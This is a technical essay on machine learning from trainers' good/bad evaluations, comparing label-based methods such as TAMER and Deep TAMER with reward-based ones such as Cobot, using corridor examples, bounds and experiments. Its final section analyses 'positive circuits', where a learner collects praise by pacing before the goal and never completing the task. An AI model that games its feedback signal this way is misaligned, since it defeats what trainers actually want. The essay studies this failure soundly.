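# Treating a trainer's feedback as labels rather than reward: what supervised learning from human evaluations gains and loses

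## Evaluations, labels and rewards

Learning from evaluative feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a person (the trainer) watches a program, robot or model (the learner) attempt a task and scores what it has just done, often simply as good or bad. Each score is an evaluation of a specific recent action and reaches the learner as a number. The number alone does not show what the trainer meant by it. A designer can build the learner to treat it as a label, which the learner predicts and acts on directly, or as a reward, which it accumulates over time. The same feedback can produce quite different behaviour depending on the designer's choice.

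Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe the setting. A learner faces a task that takes many decisions in a row. At each decision it receives a description of its situation and picks an action. A trainer who understands what good performance looks like watches and now and then sends a positive or negative signal, with a button or by saying "yes" or "no". In their experiments the trainers sat at a screen with two keys, one for good and one for bad, and knew nothing about how the learner worked inside. There is also no programmed reward, meaning no formula, written in advance, that scores the learner automatically. Knox and Stone leave it out on purpose, so that the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour. (Their word for an evaluation is "reinforcement". Other papers say "feedback" or "critique".)

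Evaluations are attractive as a source of training data because judging behaviour is easier than performing or programming it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help. Someone who cannot fly a helicopter, or write down a formula for flying one well, may be able to tell a good manoeuvre from a bad one.

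### A corridor of three cells

Suppose a learner is in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3, with a goal just past cell 3. The learner starts in cell 1 and at each turn steps towards the goal or away from it. If it steps away from the goal in cell 1, it hits a wall and stays there. The trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step away, and the run ends when the learner reaches the goal.

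The cell the learner occupies is its state, and the step it takes is its action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. For example, the learner could always step towards the goal, or it could toss a coin to choose each step.

The other terms come from reinforcement learning. A reward is a number that the learner receives at each step. The return is the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, and the learner tries to make it as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less in this sum, depending on the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. The next step's reward is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on.

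return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose for now that the trainer's evaluations are rewards. A learner that walks straight from cell 1 collects +1 three times, so at γ = 0.9 its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Starting from cell 2 it would be 1.9, and from cell 3 just 1. (Walking straight is not the only way to collect from this trainer, and not always the most lucrative.)

An action value, written Q, is the expected return from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. If the policy is to walk straight, stepping towards the goal from cell 1 has an action value of 2.71. Bumping into the wall first has an action value of −0.5 + 0.9 × 2.71, or about 1.94. The action value for the best available policy is usually written Q*.

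The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would obtain on average from that state: A = Q − V, where V is the return to expect from simply following the policy. Here something happens that matters a good deal for interpreting trainers. For a learner that already walks straight, stepping towards the goal from cell 1 has an advantage of 0, because that is what it would have done anyway. Now take a learner that tosses a coin in every cell. Its expected return from cell 1 is about 1.54. Stepping towards the goal once and then going back to coin tosses is worth about 2.19, so the very same step has an advantage of about 0.65. The corridor and the rewards are as before, and only the learner's habits differ. (The optimal advantage, A*, makes the comparison with the best policy instead, and no action can have an optimal advantage above 0.)

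### What "supervised or reinforcement learning" runs together

In supervised learning, the learner gets examples that pair an input with a label, such as an image of a printed character with the character's name, and has to predict the labels of new inputs. Supervised learning differs from reinforcement learning in at least four ways, and a learner trained by evaluations can match supervised learning in some of them and reinforcement learning in others.

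One difference is what the signal means. If a programmer, rather than a trainer, supplied the reward in the corridor, with +1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, a good first step from cell 1 would earn nothing. The learner would discover the step's value only after working backwards from the goal and finding that the step leads to a return of 0.81. A trainer who can see the goal presses "good" straight away. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on teaching robots to handle objects, states that a standard reward function leaves the learner to work out an action's long-term consequences, while the teacher's score already takes them into account. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) adds that an evaluation is informative about each action the robot performs, whereas the effect of a reward has to spread step by step across all the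 states and actions.

An evaluation might be a full judgement that already accounts for the future, or it might be one part of a total. We can't tell which from the numbers alone. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the return with a chain of three steps whose rewards are +1, +1 and +1, the same numbers that a straight walk through the corridor receives. In the chapter, the three numbers are parts of a total, but a trainer who pressed "good" three times may have meant each press as a complete judgement.

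How far ahead the learner looks is a separate setting that the designer chooses. With γ = 0 the learner is "myopic", meaning it picks the action with the best predicted immediate evaluation and ignores later ones. According to the textbook chapter, maximizing immediate reward can in general reduce access to later reward, but does no harm when each action affects only the reward that immediately follows it. Myopia also suits evaluations that are full judgements, because these already take an action's later consequences into account and adding them up would count the future twice. If each evaluation is only one instalment of a total, a myopic learner leaves out the rest. The meaning of the evaluations and the learner's foresight therefore tend to go together, but a designer can still call the evaluations rewards, set γ to 0, and get a learner that behaves just like one that treats them as labels.

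Supervised and reinforcement learning also differ in where their data come from. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, point out that the theory of supervised learning assumes inputs drawn from a fixed distribution that the learner does not control, whereas a reinforcement learner chooses its own inputs. Their example is a person walking around with a mobile phone, looking for a signal. The bars show the signal strength only at the current spot, so the person has to keep moving to find out whether somewhere else is better. Similarly, if a learner in the corridor never steps away from the goal in cell 2, the trainer never evaluates that step.

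The remaining difference is whether the signal names the right action or only scores the one taken. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the first informative advice, which suggests an action, and the second evaluative advice, which critiques what the learner has already done. Demonstration is a clear example of naming the right action. The trainer performs the task, and the learner records which action went with each state and learns from these pairs by ordinary supervised learning.

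The gap is easy to miss with only two actions, because "bad" for one step practically amounts to "take the other". It is clearer if the corridor has a third action, a jump that covers two cells and would earn +2 from the trainer. A learner that has tried only single steps and received +1 each time has no hint that the jump is better. If its untested prediction for the jump is 0, it will keep stepping. A trainer who could name actions would only need to say "jump" once. Knox and Stone offer a partial answer. An attentive trainer can mark the single step down until its prediction falls below that of the alternative, which pushes the learner to try something new. They grant that this fails if the trainer does not know about the better action or its worth.

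Some methods treat evaluations as labels by assuming that they show whether an action was right. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes policy shaping, which takes "good" to mean "this is the right action here" and "bad" to mean "this is a wrong one". If the trainer were perfectly consistent, the learner could keep every action the trainer had confirmed and rule out the rest. The evaluations would then be almost equivalent to labels naming the right action, but only for actions the learner had already tried.

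### Why the word "supervised" is contestable

A learner that treats evaluations as labels does two jobs. The first is prediction. It collects triples of state, action and evaluation, such as (cell 1, towards the goal, +1), and fits a function, called its evaluation model, that predicts the evaluation from the state and the action. Because the evaluations are numbers, this is regression, a standard supervised learning problem.

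The other job is choosing what to do, and for this the learner has only scores of its own past actions. The nearest textbook problem is the contextual bandit, in which a learner sees a situation, acts once, and receives a score for that action alone. A news site faces this problem when it shows each visitor one headline and records whether the visitor clicks, because it gets no data on the headlines it did not show. A short-sighted learner in the corridor treats every cell as a separate problem of this kind. Unlike in the standard bandit problem, however, the learner's action in the corridor determines which situation it faces next.

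A model that predicts a trainer's evaluations more accurately can be worse for choosing actions. Barto and Dietterich observe that a poor approximation of the scores may still be very helpful for finding the best action, provided that it gives that action the highest score. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away from it, into the wall. A model that predicts +5 and +4 for these steps is far from the true values, but it leads the learner to choose the right step every time. A model that predicts +0.2 and +0.3 is much closer to the true values, but it leads the learner to choose the step into the wall.

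Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had the same naming problem. In *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, on Arbital, he writes that he had been using "supervised" for any setting in which an algorithm receives concrete numerical feedback. He calls this usage extremely unusual and probably a mistake, and says he will use "reinforcement learning" from then on. He uses the new term very broadly. It need not involve a sequence of decisions, and the "environment" that issues the reward may be a human reviewer. The only essential assumption is that the algorithm actually receives its objective as numbers. Supervised learning is then the special case in which the information given to the algorithm does not depend on its behaviour, so the algorithm has no need to explore and old data stays usable.

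By that test, learning from a trainer's evaluations is not supervised learning, even at γ = 0, because what the trainer scores depends on what the learner does. Christiano supports his usage with Barto's remark that any supervised task can be converted into a reinforcement learning task. In the chapter containing that remark, Barto and Dietterich add that the conversion makes the problem harder and that the reverse conversion is not possible in general. Knox and Stone correctly apply "supervised" to modelling the trainer's evaluations. The word accurately describes how the learner fits its model, but is misleading when it suggests that somebody has told the learner what to do.

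### Three readings of an evaluation

The methods differ less in the name of the algorithm than in what the designer takes the trainer's number to represent. The literature is inconsistent on this point. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and complained that the field has no common classification of human feedback. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice* describes TAMER, the method of Knox and Stone, as adding the trainer's signal to the environment's reward, although Knox and Stone insist that their learner does not combine the two. *APPLE* (2021), a paper on robot navigation, is more careful and sorts earlier methods by how they interpret the feedback. This gives three readings, and the +1 for a first step towards the goal is enough to distinguish them.

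- **A label.** The +1 is the trainer's whole verdict on stepping towards the goal from cell 1, consequences included. The learner stores it, predicts it, and in each cell takes the step with the highest prediction. *APPLE* describes the number as the value of the behaviour on the assumption that the learner will go on to act as the trainer wants, and *Correct Me if I am Wrong* likewise treats the method as regression straight onto Q*.

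- **A reward.** The +1 is the first of several payments. The learner values the step by everything that follows from it, which at γ = 0.9 comes to 2.71 if it then walks straight, and it looks for the policy with the largest return.

- **A comment on current behaviour.** The +1 means "better than what you have been doing", which makes it an estimate of the advantage. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) is the source of this reading, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts it. Here the coin-tossing learner earns praise for a step that should earn the straight walker nothing at all, so a trainer who stops pressing "good" may only have come to expect the step.

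## The case for treating evaluations as labels

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), treats a trainer's +1 as a complete judgment of an action. Their argument for doing so holds only if the trainer behaves in particular ways.

### What the argument asks of a trainer

The trainer has to foresee where an action leads. Knox and Stone (2008) designed the learner in *TAMER* to maximise the immediate evaluation instead of the return, on the assumption that the trainer already considers each action's long-term effects. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem that they used a year later, a car sits between two steep hills and has to roll back and forth to gather enough momentum to reach the top of one of them. A trainer who understands this will praise the car for rolling away from the goal at the right moment. If the trainer praises only movement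 towards the goal, the car will learn to push forward and will stay in the valley.

The trainer also has to respond quickly. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (Alkoby, Rath and Stone, 2018) gives chess as an example of a task whose programmed reward arrives only at the end, so any earlier move might deserve the credit. When a trainer reacts within a second or so, only the last few actions are candidates for credit. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal) includes both promptness and foresight in its description of an evaluation as a "trivially delayed, full judgment".

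Treating evaluations as labels also assumes that each evaluation is about recent behaviour. A trainer who presses "good" to encourage a struggling learner, or to acknowledge an improvement over the last ten minutes, is not judging the last action.

If all of this holds, every evaluation is a label for a state and an action that the learner can identify, and the learner can take whichever action has the highest predicted evaluation. Knox and Stone concede in their 2009 paper that a reinforcement learning algorithm could use the trainer's evaluations in place of a reward function, but they consider this unnecessary computation because the evaluations already define a policy. Alkoby and colleagues likewise argue that people give feedback on the return, so the learner doesn't need to pass value back from later states to earlier ones.

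If this argument is right, adding up future evaluations is wasteful but not necessarily harmful. Whether it does harm depends on how people actually press the buttons, which Knox and Stone did not test in 2009. They could cite published measurements of human response times to support the assumption of promptness, but they had little beyond intuition to support the assumption of foresight, and they openly presented it as an assertion: "we assert that a trainer can directly label behavior".

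### TAMER step by step

Write H(s, a) for the evaluation that the trainer would give to action a in state s, and Ĥ(s, a) for the evaluation model's prediction of it. In the 2009 version the model starts with no preferences, and the learner goes round the same loop at every time step:

1. It reads the trainer's signal h, if any, since the previous step.
2. If h is not 0, it computes an error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the action it has just taken, and adjusts the model to make the error smaller.
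3. It observes its new state, predicts the evaluation of every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

In the corridor example, the model now stores a separate prediction for each cell and step, and the step size is 0.2, so each update removes a fifth of the error. Every prediction starts at 0, so the learner picks at random and, for example, bumps into the wall in cell 1. The trainer gives −0.5, and the prediction for that step falls to −0.1. The prediction for stepping towards the goal is still 0, now the higher of the two, so the learner tries that step next. The trainer gives +1, so the error is 1 and the prediction rises to 0.2. On the next two runs it rises to 0.36 and then to 0.488.

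After three presses the prediction is still less than half of what the trainer actually gives. Knox and Stone accept this. Training is so short and the updates so small that the model may never reach the true values, and they ask only that it put the actions in the right order:

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

A separate entry for every state would be impractical in a game like Tetris, where the player stacks falling pieces in a grid and clears a row by filling it. A board 10 squares wide and 20 high has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible configurations. Knox and Stone instead describe the board with 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty squares with a block somewhere above them). They describe an action by how it changes those numbers, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the changes. One press therefore changes the predictions for many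 boards. If the trainer presses "bad" after a placement that creates a hole, the weight on holes goes down, and so does the prediction for similar placements on boards the learner has never seen.

The learner skips the update when the trainer is silent. Knox and Stone reason that a silent trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped giving feedback because the learner is already doing well. Recording each silence as an evaluation of 0 would gradually reduce an approved action's lead over untried ones. Skipping silences lets the learner keep performing the task after the trainer has left. But it also means the learner learns nothing when a trainer stays silent on purpose to mean "neither good nor bad".

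### Sharing one press among several actions

In Tetris the learner placed less than one piece a second, slowly enough for a trainer to judge each placement separately. In Mountain Car it chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer responded to an action by pressing a key, the learner had already taken several more.

Knox and Stone handle this by treating the delay as uncertain. They assume that each press targets a single action and choose a probability density f for how long ago that action took place. The credit of an action is the probability that it was the target, which is the area under f over the interval the action occupied:

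credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from the action's end to its start, measured in seconds before the press

For Mountain Car, the delay was assumed to be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, so its density is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 per second inside that range and 0 outside it. Suppose a press arrives just as an action ends. That action took up the last 0.15 seconds, which is too recent for anyone to have reacted to it, so it gets no credit. The action before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago. Only 0.10 seconds of it fall inside the range, so its credit is 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.25. The two actions before that lie wholly inside the range and get 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 each, which brings the total credit to 1.

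The learner then blends the descriptions of these actions in proportion to their credit, predicts one evaluation for the blend and uses the error to correct the model's weights. If the three actions have separate entries in the model, all starting at 0, a press of +1 with a step size of 0.2 raises them by 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075. The action that the trainer meant gets some of the approval and its neighbours get the rest. Knox and Stone admit that the single-target assumption will sometimes be wrong, but expect the damage to be small because the credit is spread out. Over many presses, an action that deserves praise should receive more of it than actions that happened around the same time.

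No delay distribution helps if the trainer is judging a different situation from the one the learner has recorded. Knox and colleagues found this when they taught Nexi, a wheeled robot, to move in relation to an object the trainer carried. The robot needed time to accelerate after each change of action, so trainers could be judging one movement when the learner had already recorded the next. Making each action last longer (2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 for the others) fixed this. Sessions failed most often because the object left the range of the tracking cameras. The robot kept acting on the object's last known position, while the trainer judged it by the object's actual position. After the researchers added an alarm, they taught the four remaining behaviours successfully, one after another.

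### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris-playing agents. Five of the trainers knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. Each trainer practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone reported the third. They compared the results with published figures for agents that learned without a trainer.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best lines per game | Games needed to reach it |
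|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned by far the fastest, but its final performance was far below the best. The genetic algorithm, which searches among policies without predicting evaluations or action values, eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the player further. Knox and Stone could not attribute TAMER's limited performance to a poor description of the board, since some of the strongest players used the same kind of weighted sum. In 2008 they suggested two other causes. One was TAMER's use of small updates with a fixed step size, which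 had also worked poorly for ordinary reinforcement learners in Tetris. The other was that a weighted sum flexible enough to express an excellent policy may not be flexible enough to predict a person's evaluations.

In Mountain Car the comparison was closer. Nineteen people each trained three cars, the first as practice, for 20 episodes per car (an episode is one attempt at the hill). Knox and Stone compared the trained cars with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learned from a programmed reward of −1 per time step. They tuned one version to do as well as possible over the first 3 episodes and the other over the first 20. The average trained car consistently beat the 3-episode version. It beat the 20-episode version for five episodes, after which the two were about level. The best five trainers' cars outperformed both versions, and the worst five trainers'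 cars did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

These results are good evidence that a person can save a learner a great deal of practice, but weaker evidence for treating evaluations as labels, because every competitor learned without a trainer. Neither experiment included a learner that received the same presses and added them up as reward. That comparison is needed to show that labels are the better interpretation.

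### Deep TAMER

A weighted sum of hand-picked numbers is no use when the learner sees only screen pixels. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. They describe the problem as "exactly one of supervised machine learning", given that the learner always picks the action with the highest prediction.

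A network has many more than 22 weights to learn, and a trainer can supply only so many evaluations in a sitting (about 1,000 in this experiment). Warnell and colleagues addressed this shortage in two ways. Before the trainer began, they taught part of the network, using only recordings of random play, to compress two successive screen images (51,200 numbers in all) into 100 numbers from which it could reconstruct them. They also stored every evaluation and reused it. The trainer pressed a key about once every 25 time steps, while the learner updated its model from the stored evaluations every 10 time steps, as well as immediately after each new press.

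They changed the way credit works as well. TAMER corrects one prediction for the whole blend of recent actions, so it is content when the blend comes out right, even if one action in it is rated too high and another too low. Deep TAMER compares the press with the prediction for each action separately and weights each squared error by that action's credit:

loss = credit × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Nine trainers first played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a learner for 15 minutes. On average the learners passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine ended up playing better than the person who had trained them. Warnell and colleagues also had nine people train the original TAMER on the same game screens. It failed to learn a useful policy, probably because a weighted sum was too simple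 for pixel input. Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the game's score also failed in the same 15 minutes. In earlier work they had not learned a successful policy even after 50 to 100 million steps.

The result comes from a single game, bowling, which suits the method because playing well is hard but seeing how many pins have fallen is easy. Warnell and colleagues tried two delay distributions. One was a gamma distribution suggested by Knox and Stone, which gives only about 1% of the credit to actions more than two seconds old. The other spread the credit evenly over roughly the last four seconds, so about half went to those older actions. The even distribution worked better, probably because trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen before giving feedback, by which time the important actions were two to four seconds old.

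These trainers judged each throw after watching its result, rather than by predicting it. Their evaluations took the consequences into account, as the argument requires, but only because the consequences in Bowling arrive within four seconds. This success is little evidence of how well the approach would work in tasks where a trainer would have to judge an action minutes before its results.

### When the argument goes through

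To see how good the evaluation model has to be, suppose that a task ends within T steps and that true success is measured by rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, which the learner never sees. For simplicity, later rewards count in full. Suppose also that Ĥ is within ε of Q* for every action in every state the learner visits. V*(s) is the highest Q* of any action available in state s.

Let a* be the best action in a state and let â be the action with the highest prediction, which the learner takes. Then

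Q*(s, â) ≥ Ĥ(s, â) − ε ≥ Ĥ(s, a*) − ε ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 2ε

The first and last inequalities hold because the model's error is never more than ε, and the middle one holds because the learner chose â over a*. At worst, the model's estimate is ε too high for the chosen action and ε too low for the best one, so one greedy choice loses at most 2ε in value if the learner acts perfectly from then on.

It won't act perfectly, of course, since it will use the same model at the next step. But the losses only add up. The value Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward at step t plus the best return available from the next state (on average, if chance is involved), so the loss at step t is

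V*(sₜ) − rₜ − V*(sₜ₊₁)

Add these losses over the whole run and every V* cancels except the first, because nothing remains to be earned at the end. What is left is V*(s₁) − (r₁ + … + r_T), the gap between the best possible return and the one the learner obtained. This gap consists of at most T losses of at most 2ε each:

shortfall ≤ 2εT

With ε = 0.05 and T = 100, the learner falls short of the best possible return by at most 10. That guarantee is useful if the best return is 100, but not if it is 10. Discounting later rewards stops the bound from growing with the length of the task. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the bound is 2ε ÷ (1 − γ) = 1.

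The condition applies to the states the learner visits under its own policy. A watching trainer gives feedback in those same states, which is a strength of training by evaluation. But the condition also covers actions the learner has never tried there. In the corridor with the extra jump, a model that predicts 0 for a jump worth much more has a large ε, so the bound guarantees very little.

A trainer's numbers are not in the units of Q*. Suppose success in the corridor is measured by a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, discounted at γ = 0.9. In cell 3, stepping to the goal has a Q* of 1 and stepping away has a Q* of 0.81, but the trainer gives +1 and −0.5. A model that predicted this trainer perfectly would be off by 1.31 on the second action. The bound would then allow a loss of 2.62 per step in a task whose maximum return is 1, even though this learner goes straight to the goal and loses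 nothing.

It loses nothing because the trainer ranks the actions in each cell in the same order as Q* does, and this is the premise on which the whole argument rests. If the evaluations rank actions as Q* does, and the model ranks them as the evaluations do, greedy choice is optimal whatever the numbers are. The 2εT bound covers the case in which the model is slightly wrong, once its predictions have been put on the same scale as Q*. (Adding a constant to all the evaluations in one state makes no difference, since it moves every action there by the same amount.)

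The bound also shows that more data can't correct a trainer's errors. A Mountain Car trainer who praises only movement towards the goal may be perfectly consistent, and a model could learn to predict every press. But the model would still be far from Q*, because it would have learned the trainer's error.

### What a designer gains

The gain with the most direct evidence is speed, which comes largely from avoiding delayed credit assignment. The designer can also use the ordinary tools of supervised learning. Knox and Stone require only a method that can learn from one example at a time, adapt if the trainer's standards change, and generalise to new states. They used a weighted sum, Warnell and colleagues used a neural network, and the Nexi robot predicted each evaluation from the most similar situations it had already met. The designer can also test the model on held-out data. In *GUIDE*,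 Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate their trainers' feedback and held back one run in five to check that it had not merely memorised the rest. As the bound implies, such a test measures how well the model predicts the trainer and can't show whether the trainer ranks actions correctly.

Trainers also gain control over the learner, since they can teach it something different without changing the program. Knox and colleagues demonstrated this by teaching Nexi five behaviours with the same algorithm, among them approaching the object, turning away from it and keeping a conversational distance. One of the researchers did all the training, so the demonstration doesn't show whether novices could do the same. Other studies offer more evidence on novices. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), members of the public, mostly families and groups of friends,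 trained TAMER learners to play Super Mario for up to 15 minutes. The researchers kept data from 498 people and discarded data from 63, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions or pressed the two buttons alternately at random. In *CREW* (2024), 50 people trained a version of Deep TAMER that can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any direction of movement.

### What recent work keeps

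*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists TAMER among the first methods to resemble the present-day training of language models on human judgements, because it learns a model of people's scores and then uses that model to choose actions. Robotics researchers still use it as a starting point. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reviews it in a study of how a robot's appearance relates to overly positive feedback, a bias that a learner like TAMER would reproduce. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August 2026, says the central theoretical contribution of this family of methods is to recognise that human feedback is not a reward in the technical sense. The same review classifies TAMER as "reward replacement". The two descriptions are compatible, because the learner maximises the predicted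 evaluation in place of the reward, but only one step at a time.

More recent methods for real-time feedback tend to keep the evaluation model but stop choosing actions short-sightedly. Zhang and colleagues built a strong version of Deep TAMER as a baseline for GUIDE, but their own method treats each evaluation as a reward, because two rewards can be added, while a label that already stands for an action's whole future is hard to combine with a reward from the environment. Under GUIDE, the trainer moves a mouse along a scale throughout the session, which also eliminates periods without feedback, and the researchers assume a constant feedback delay instead of a distribution of delays.

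In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) then questioned the regression itself. They found in the feedback from GUIDE's 50 trainers that the same trainer had often given very different scores to nearly identical stretches of behaviour at least 100 time steps apart. A model that regresses on the raw scores has to reconcile these contradictions, so they compared only evaluations from the same five seconds, ignored small differences, and trained the model to predict which of two stretches had scored higher. With the 15 trainers who had done best on a set of cognitive tests, this beat regression in all three games they tried. With all 50, it did slightly worse than regression in one game, until they let the trainers' models vote on each comparison.

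This is a serious criticism of fitting a model to raw scores, but it doesn't extend to all supervised learning from evaluations, because learning to predict comparisons is also supervised learning, with the comparisons as labels. The experiment then used both models as rewards for a reinforcement learner, so its result doesn't show whether a learner should look ahead.

### The price

An evaluation carries less information than a correction, and the difference can be large. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, 12 people taught a simulated robot arm four tasks, each starting from ten demonstrations. On three of the tasks, the arm initially succeeded in 20% to 28% of attempts. Its success rate reached 32% to 42% when trainers could only mark behaviour as good or bad, and 90% to 94% when they could also steer it. The evaluation-only version differed from TAMER because it imitated behaviour marked as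 good and discarded the rest. However, its poor results were partly due to imprecise timing, which is a problem for every method in this section.

Knox and colleagues identify a drawback specific to short-sighted learning. A learner that never looks beyond its current action needs the trainer to teach it the correct action in every context, such as turning left at a certain corner. A learner that looked ahead would need to be taught only which outcomes are good, and could work out the turns itself. In the corridor, the first learner needs three presses and the second needs one. The evaluation model reduces the trainer's work by generalising from one corner to similar ones, but where corners differ, the trainer still has to teach the correct turns. Knox and colleagues therefore describe foresight as a way to lighten the trainer's work and to teach more complex behaviour in shorter sessions,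 and they were already experimenting with higher discount factors. Knox and Stone had also left for future work the tasks in which a trainer cannot judge promptly because the behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late.

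## The case for treating evaluations as reward

The main argument for adding up evaluations over time is that a reward can convey a goal as well as a way of reaching it. Knox and Stone (2014) made and tested this argument in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They also gave learners the same evaluations and varied only how far ahead the learners looked, a comparison missing from their Tetris and Mountain Car experiments.

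### Teaching a goal instead of a route

Suppose the corridor trainer gives +1 only for reaching the goal, silence counts as a reward of 0, and the learner knows where each action leads. Suppose the learner also has the extra action, a jump over two cells. At γ = 0.9, a route with one jump takes two moves and is worth 0.9, while three single steps are worth 0.81. The far-sighted learner will therefore use the jump even if the trainer never thought of it. It can also adapt if someone blocks the corridor and opens a side passage, because the reward for arriving still applies even though the trainer's old praise for particular steps would be out of date.

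Knox and Stone claim that reward has both of these advantages and also makes the trainer's work easier. They expect the advantages to be larger when the learner can plan with a model of what its actions do.

However, a designer can't control what trainers express. A trainer who gives +1 for each step along the preferred route and −1 for any other step conveys only the route, no matter how far ahead the learner looks. Many of Knox and Stone's participants described training in roughly this way. Even when the evaluations contain information about the goal, treating them as reward works only if maximizing their total leads the learner to do the task, and this condition turned out to be harder to meet.

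### Cobot and the kitchen learner

Researchers treated evaluations as reward before TAMER existed. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes Cobot, a program that was a character in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people chat in shared rooms. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users to each other or staying silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker reward or punishment. Cobot credited each evaluation to its latest chosen action, and its reinforcement learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions.

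Users wanted different things, so Cobot learned separate values for each user and combined those of whoever was in the room. This also stopped a few enthusiasts from determining its behaviour for everyone. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues counted only 3,171 evaluations from 254 users over five months, or about 12 per user. Cobot still learned to match the preferences of users who expressed clear ones, and it behaved noticeably differently when its most dedicated trainers were present.

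Average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, proved inadequate. Isbell and colleagues found that users' preferences changed as they grew used to Cobot or bored with it, and that satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback. A fall in reward could therefore mean that users were either annoyed or content, which is a problem for a learner that aims only to increase total reward.

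Thomaz and Breazeal took a similar approach in 2008 with a learner that had to complete a cooking task in a simulated kitchen. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* recounts that the learner used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience, to maximise the sum of a programmed reward and the trainer's evaluations. The evaluations made it learn faster, and it did better still when trainers could also suggest actions.

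Both systems counted future reward but discounted it steeply. Cobot's discount factor was 0.7 and the kitchen learner's was 0.75, whereas researchers who use a programmed reward rarely go below 0.9. At γ = 0.7, a reward ten actions away counts for less than 3% of its full value. Knox and Stone found the same tendency in every earlier system they examined. A simulated prosthetic arm with a discount factor of 0.99 was an apparent exception, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13%. TAMER, at γ = 0, was the extreme case. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before, and Knox and Stone wanted to know whether there was a good reason for it.

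### Positive circuits

People who train learners tend to praise more than they criticise. In the kitchen study, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative evaluations in the first quarter of the session, when the learner was generally at its worst. Over all the sessions, 69.8% of evaluations were positive. Knox and Stone then checked 46 of their own trainers, 27 from Tetris and 19 from Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more praise than criticism, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers had mostly given praise even though their learners couldn't clear ten lines a game.

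This bias does little harm to a short-sighted learner, which only compares the actions available in its current state, but a learner that adds up evaluations can gain by prolonging the run. The corridor trainer gives +1 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. In cell 3, the learner can finish and collect a last +1, or it can step back to cell 2 for −0.5 and forward again for +1, and repeat this forever, gaining 0.5 each time.

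Let V₂ and V₃ be the returns from pacing between cells 2 and 3, starting in each of those cells. At γ = 0.9,

V₂ = 1 + 0.9 V₃

V₃ = −0.5 + 0.9 V₂

which gives V₂ ≈ 2.89 and V₃ ≈ 2.11. In cell 3, then, turning back is worth 2.11 and finishing is worth 1. From cell 1, the learner gets 1 + 0.9 × 2.89 ≈ 3.61 by walking up to the goal and pacing in front of it, compared with 2.71 for finishing. The best way to collect this trainer's praise is never to reach the goal.

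Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had already identified this as the "positive circuits" problem. How far ahead a learner must look before it falls into one depends on the trainer. For a general γ, the pacing learner's return from cell 3 is

V₃ = (γ − 0.5) ÷ (1 − γ²)

This exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.82. If the trainer stays silent when the learner steps away, the threshold falls to about 0.62. If the trainer gives −1 for a step away, the rewards from each round trip cancel out and pacing is never worthwhile.

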